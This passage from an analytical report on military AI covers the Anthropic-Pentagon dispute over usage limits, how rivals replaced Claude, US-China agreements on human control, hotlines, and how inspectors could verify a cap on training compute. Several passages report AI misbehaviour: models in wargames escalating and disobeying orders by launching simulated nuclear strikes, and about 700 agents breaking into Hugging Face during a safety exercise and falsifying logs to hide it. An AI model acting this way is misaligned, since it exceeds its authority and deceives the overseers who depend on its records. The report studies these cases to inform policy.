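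The other argument was that commanders need tools that work when they expect them to. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander under missile attack could work that way. Katsas warned that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may refuse the government's business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful uses.

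These are good reasons not to depend on a supplier with such terms. They are weaker reasons to label it a security risk, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The appeal to elected control also has a weakness, because much of what is "lawful" for autonomous weapons depends on a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can withdraw. A promise to stay within the law therefore restrains the Pentagon less than it seems to.

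Both sides argued from the fact that nobody can fully predict what a large model will do. Anthropic gave this as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon gave it as a reason to distrust Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Unpredictability therefore cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and turned to other suppliers with similar technology.

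### How soon rivals filled the gap

Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, within hours of the break.

OpenAI nevertheless says that it kept similar limits. In a statement of 8 July, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said that the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. As written, these limits are at least as strict as those Anthropic had asked for, so it is hard to see why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and rejected Anthropic's.

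One possibility is that the wording differs in practice. A ban on directing autonomous weapons is compatible with an "any lawful use" clause if it forbids only what law and Pentagon policy already forbid, but such a ban adds little. Amodei took roughly this view in a memo to his staff, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the contract. Another possibility is that the quarrel had become personal and political by then, as Lin's findings suggest. OpenAI also described its role more modestly, saying companies should help inform such decisions and not make them alone.

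The January order applies to every AI contract, so it would require the same clause of Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. Hegseth's remark implies that none of them had asked for Anthropic's limits, but he was bargaining at the time and had an interest in making Anthropic think it was alone. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain, and reports close ties between the armed forces and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

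Signing a new supplier was much quicker than replacing the old one. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Claude. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By 20 November, Michael had said that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". The switch therefore took between three and nine months, even though rival models were available on the first day. Anthropic had been the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks, and the software around a model takes longer to replace than the model itself.

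### What a refusal can achieve

An army needs only one willing supplier. If it has four to choose from, each equally likely to refuse or agree, and they decide independently, all four will refuse only about 6 percent of the time. If the other three always follow the first, the chance rises to 50 percent. A single company's refusal therefore matters mostly through its influence on the others.

Anthropic had some influence of this kind. OpenAI felt it had to publish limits on the same two uses, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Former service secretaries, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges also filed briefs supporting Anthropic, while Thayer filed one supporting the Pentagon. Few earlier decisions about military software had drawn so many people into a public argument.

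A supplier also has more bargaining power when nobody else can match its product. In April, while the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was in force, White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos. Michael said in May that the model was "a separate national security moment". But such leads tend to be short, and an army that runs an open-weight model has no supplier that can refuse its requests. One such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, marked at least one target in 79 percent of its responses in the Vals tests.

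The tests also suggest that a developer may not be able to enforce its own limits. Rules that Anthropic announced on 8 October forbid customers to use Claude to build targeting software. Yet Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked targets in 6 percent of its responses to satellite images, and the newer Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. The appeal court had worried that Claude would refuse too much, but these generally available models refused less than Anthropic intended. The Pentagon's version may behave differently.

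Refusing was expensive, but Anthropic could afford it. The company told the courts that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and some contractors may drop its products entirely as a precaution. It still went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A firm that depended on defence contracts could not have taken the same risk.

Lin's ruling protects a supplier from punishment for criticising the government, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling, unless the full court overturns it, lets the Pentagon treat restrictions that a supplier builds into its product as a security risk. A company that made a similar refusal in 2027 could keep its other customers but would probably lose its military contracts.

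Congress could solve the problem of substitution inside the United States by putting the same limits on every supplier. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. A Senate bill mentioned in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* is more modest and deals with how large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report incidents. Even a strict American law would not stop foreign armies from using any model they could build or download.

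## What the United States and China have agreed, and what could be checked, 2024 to 2026

By late 2026 the two governments had agreed in writing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that they would hold talks on AI and warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit how much military AI either side builds or fields. A US official said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in other military decisions, but neither government has published a text of that agreement. Outside experts have proposed stronger agreements, including caps on the compute used to train a model. Inspectors could check such a cap by counting chips, but they would miss copied models, and better training methods would soon make the cap too high.

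### From Lima to Shenzhen

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The agreement took a year of hard negotiation, according to CNAS (2026). American and Chinese experts had already found common ground on it in unofficial talks, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), a lack of shared definitions had hindered the experts, so they published a joint glossary that August.

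Experiments give the idea some support. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2024 test in which five language models played national leaders who could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In later tests of 12 newer models, some disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Nothing was at stake in these simulations, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in a real crisis.

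The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could still be used to assess whether a radar signal was a missile and to rank the possible responses, with a president given three minutes to choose one. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI further into nuclear and related systems. The political scientist Sheena Greitens points out in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* that the statement is very hard to verify.

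The Lima statement may hold without verification, because few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. The main exception is a government that expects an enemy's first strike to kill its leaders. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter so that officers in a bunker could still launch its missiles after such a strike. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls the Lima statement a valuable first step that leaves much to do. An article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed extending the statement to the other nuclear powers and working out how to verify it.

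The two governments went more than two years without official talks devoted to AI. The last round was in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks, and set up a dialogue when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI of any kind, and announced a channel for reporting incidents, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

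| Meeting | In both governments' published accounts | In one government's account, or in an official's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI; a channel for AI incidents | China: AI "must be kept under human control"; a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces |
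| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military AI | China: AI should always remain under human control. Trump: "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: human involvement in military decisions |

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His remark would be the most important item in the table if it were in a joint text, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for human control of AI in general but does not mention military decisions.

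Bessent also described the agreement in three different ways during the interview. He first referred to "any military decisions", which would require a person to approve each target that a drone picks. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would exempt small ones. Finally, he said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". Almost any war that a government starts on purpose would meet that condition, even if machines chose every target afterwards. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Congress could settle the American meaning by law, but a June bill from Senator Mark Kelly on human responsibility in defence systems has not passed.

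Both governments still want to win the competition over AI. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After Shenzhen he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Bessent saw no conflict between competing and keeping humans involved, because he thought the two were unrelated. A rule on use does leave both countries free to build AI, but requiring a person to approve a decision slows it down, and speed is one of the main advantages that both armed forces want from AI.

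### China's position and its practice

In a December 2021 paper for the Geneva weapons talks, China said that states should not seek absolute military advantage through AI, that humans should keep meaningful control, and that military AI must comply with humanitarian law, according to a commentary in Global Times. Lonergan quotes the paper's warning that AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". In 2023 China also called on governments, especially the major powers, to be prudent in developing military AI. Its foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, while Washington divides the subject among several agencies.

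These commitments leave China a lot of room. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning only autonomous weapons that meet all five of these conditions: they are lethal, work without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would buy a weapon they could not switch off, so such a ban would restrict China's army very little.

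Some of the evidence on what China's People's Liberation Army is doing comes from its purchasing. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines thousands of requests for bids that the army published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the army wants, which it may not get. QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) reports that at a parade in September 2025 China displayed ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous jets designed to fly beside piloted ones. Equipment shown in a parade may be far from ready. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

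None of this openly breaks China's stated policy, which covers how armies should use AI and does not require them to build less of it. But outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese commanders have meaningful control, and Beijing refused to sign even the non-binding summit texts of 2024 and 2026. The Global Times commentary condemns American AI targeting in detail and does not discuss the Chinese army's own programmes. China's written position is therefore better evidence of what Beijing is willing to discuss than of what its army will do.

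### Hotlines and rules for accidents

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of war by mistake without limiting arms. Lonergan places the September agreement in this category. The dialogue and the incident channel would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan thinks they could still reduce the risk of accidental escalation, and uses the Cold War as a guide.

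The best-known Cold War example is the hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the following June. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why US carrier aircraft had taken off. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

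The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with accidents before they became crises. In the 1960s, Soviet and American warships often cut across each other's paths or practised attacks on each other. Under the agreement, signed on 25 May 1972, the day before the missile agreements, the two navies promised to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and not aim guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks. Naval officers met every year to review incidents. Serious incidents became much rarer, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the rules did not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

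Incidents with AI would be harder to handle than a collision between ships, where both captains know what happened and who was involved. The victim of a cyberattack may not know who is responsible, or whether a person ordered it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If agents did this to a Chinese military network, Beijing would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

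Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. A report would also reveal something about the sender's weaknesses to a rival, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

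Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed more specific rules in September, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson proposed that only humans should be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications or on its most important infrastructure. Jiang proposed forbidding AI to attack nuclear command systems or decide to use nuclear weapons on its own, and adding protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

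Jiang's hotline would work better with Sisson's rule. If a Chinese defensive program detected an intrusion and automatically attacked the network it came from, and an American program responded in the same way, the exchange could do serious damage within seconds, before anyone picked up a phone. If a person had to approve each attack on critical systems, the exchange would pause for that approval, giving officials time to call. The rule would also make the hotline harder to abuse. A government that had attacked on purpose might call and claim that its AI had malfunctioned, but even a genuine malfunction of this kind would breach the rule, so the government would still be accountable.

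A shared definition of meaningful control would be harder to write. Jiang concludes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that researchers need to study real military systems to find out what such control looks like in practice. Diplomats in Geneva have argued about similar phrases for more than a decade.

It is also unclear whether anyone in Beijing would answer a hotline. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their US counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Beijing also suspended military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of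 Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides restored them in November 2023 but have made limited use of them since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

Rules about ships and aircraft have done somewhat better. The two countries signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, although it did not prevent a collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane three years later. Their officers still meet under it, and met in Shanghai the same week as the Shenzhen talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Washington can also be the slower side, as in November, when disagreements among the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department were holding up the planned crisis memorandum, which Beijing wanted, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*.

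Freeman's explanation is a reason for setting up a channel for written messages, like the one created in 1963. A junior officer who is afraid to speak to an American can still pass on a text, which leaders can read before deciding what to do. Such a channel would be too slow to help in an exchange that lasts seconds, but it could prevent retaliation the next day.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations can support, according to VOA. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning institute in Washington, suggests that the two countries go a little further by setting up an "AI red phone" and defining in advance what kind of threat from advanced AI would justify slowing development.

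### How inspectors would check a cap on compute

Unlike confidence-building measures, a cap on compute would limit what states build. The most detailed draft of such a cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 took. Existing models could stay in use. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be registered and monitored.

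The limit of 16 chips follows from the cap. The compute *C* in a training run is

*C* = *N* × *v* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *v* is the top speed of each chip in operations per second, *u* is the share of that speed achieved in practice, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second and usually achieves about 40 percent of it in training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A cluster of 10,000 of the newest chips would need 28 hours.

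Checking would begin at the factories. Few can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number in a register as it leaves and require the owner to report every sale. China makes its own AI chips, so its factories would have to take part. Inspectors would also have to find millions of chips sold before the register existed.

In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne propose checking where a chip is by timing how long it takes to respond to a signal from a trusted computer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal must travel both ways, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the computer. That is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai. The method requires a secret key inside the chip, so that another device cannot respond in its place.

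Inspectors would also visit the data centres, where they would need to check only a random sample of the chips. If a site has 100,000 chips on the register and the owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips had been doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would pick a few short stretches of the run at random, repeat them on chips they trusted, and check that the results matched the fingerprints. If a developer had hidden part of a large run, some fingerprints would not match any record.

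Finally, the parties would look for undeclared clusters. At the power use CoreWeave reports for its racks, 10,000 of the newest chips draw about 19 megawatts before cooling. That requires a large grid connection, which intelligence agencies might notice. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as three home electric car chargers, so the parties would have to rely on sales records and informers to find a cluster of that size.

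### What a compute cap would miss

A cap on training does not affect models that already exist. An army that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro could run a thousand copies without training anything, and inspectors who found the file on a disk would learn little, since anyone may have it. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of existing models more strictly, to 10^23 operations, but smaller training runs are easier to hide. Limiting copies would also require a cap on running models, which would affect every hospital and bank that uses one.

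Better training methods are a more serious problem, because they weaken the cap each year. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, after three years 10^24 operations would achieve as much as 2 × 10^26 do now. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap by a factor of 216. Sixteen H100s could reach that lower cap in eight or nine days, so the register would have to include clusters far smaller than 16 chips. Progress would probably be slower under a cap, since researchers need compute to test new methods. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient, but inspectors would have to watch what scientists work on, which is much harder than counting chips.

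A cap would therefore be most useful against a large, sudden attempt to build a model far beyond existing ones. It would do little to limit the military AI of 2026, such as targeting software and office agents, because most of it can run on models that already exist.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A government that wants a limit may still reject inspections that expose its weak points, a problem Coe and Vaynman analyse in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020). Suppose a state gains 40 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. It will comply only if inspections catch cheating at least two times in three. If the agreement is worth 20 to each side, but inspections this thorough expose secrets worth 30, both sides will refuse, although both want the limit.

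Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the arms races before the Second World War, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had good reason to worry, because American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Inspectors at a US data centre might learn how Anthropic or OpenAI trains its models and where the software is vulnerable.

Negotiators can reduce the problem by limiting an inspection to one narrow question. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by using a detector to measure the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives this example and argues that AI has nothing like it, because no measurement can yet reveal in advance whether a model will do harm. This is a strong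 objection to any treaty that limits what models can do, but a weaker one to a cap on compute, because the number, location and power use of chips are physical facts. In the earlier numerical example, a method that caught as many cheats but exposed secrets worth only 10 would make the agreement worthwhile. Shavit's fingerprints are an attempt at such a method, though inspectors would still have to repeat parts of a secret training run somewhere both sides trusted.

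### The case against, and the case for partial limits

Dodge and Hochberg think this whole approach is a category error. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and plan a hacking campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They also cite the political scientist Colin Gray, who argued that adversaries cannot agree on meaningful limits because their political aims conflict. As a warning, they point to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread nuclear technology for civilian use. Some of the equipment and trained staff later helped weapons programmes.

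Their point about the legal brief is right, and it rules out most treaties on what armies may do with a general model. Their claim that computing time and electricity cannot be inspected or capped goes too far, because both leave physical traces. The missile agreements of 1972 are an obvious counterexample to Gray's argument, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed them while arming opposite sides in Vietnam. Moscow's poor record of compliance is a good reason to avoid agreements that depend on trust, but the 1972 limits relied on satellites for verification.

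They are more persuasive about leaks. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for misstating the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. If the United States cannot keep track of chips that its own companies design, an international register would also lose track of some. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key supplies will last five to ten years. If those estimates are right, the best time to start a register is soon, while few factories make the chips.

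*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight counts and finds AI the hardest to control on every one. It argues that AI has more strategic value than those weapons and no substitutes, that its civilian and military versions are inseparable, and that economic and military motives both favor developing it. It also argues that software is hard to observe, entry is cheap, leading in AI brings prestige instead of the shame attached to poison gas, and governments have years to act rather than the decades they once had.

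At least three of the eight counts mostly restate the fact that AI is useful to civilians as well as soldiers, so the counts are less independent than they look. Dasdan also classes biological weapons as observable because they need facilities, but the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons industry for more than a decade. The score for AI leaves out the chips and power stations that software depends on. As evidence, Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite diplomatic talks. But what armies do while fighting each other is weak evidence of what rivals can agree to in peacetime.

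A narrower agreement, such as Sisson's rule against letting AI attack nuclear command systems on its own, would do better on most of the same counts. No company earns money from such attacks, so there is no economic motive to oppose the rule. Few states could carry out such an attack, and the United States and China would both suffer from an accident. CNAS likewise argues that the two countries could agree on measures against accidents without unrealistic limits on military technology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* accepts that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggests confidence-building measures in the meantime.

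The narrow rule would still be hard to verify. Neither country will let the other inspect its cyber weapons, so each would find out about a violation only after an attack, if it could trace the attack at all. Governments could check much of a register of large data centres from outside, using satellite images, power records and chip sales, though the register would not limit anything by itself. It would also reveal less than an inspection of the work inside the data centres. A register might give each side some warning of a very large project, but it would not show whether the other's army was running the models it already had.
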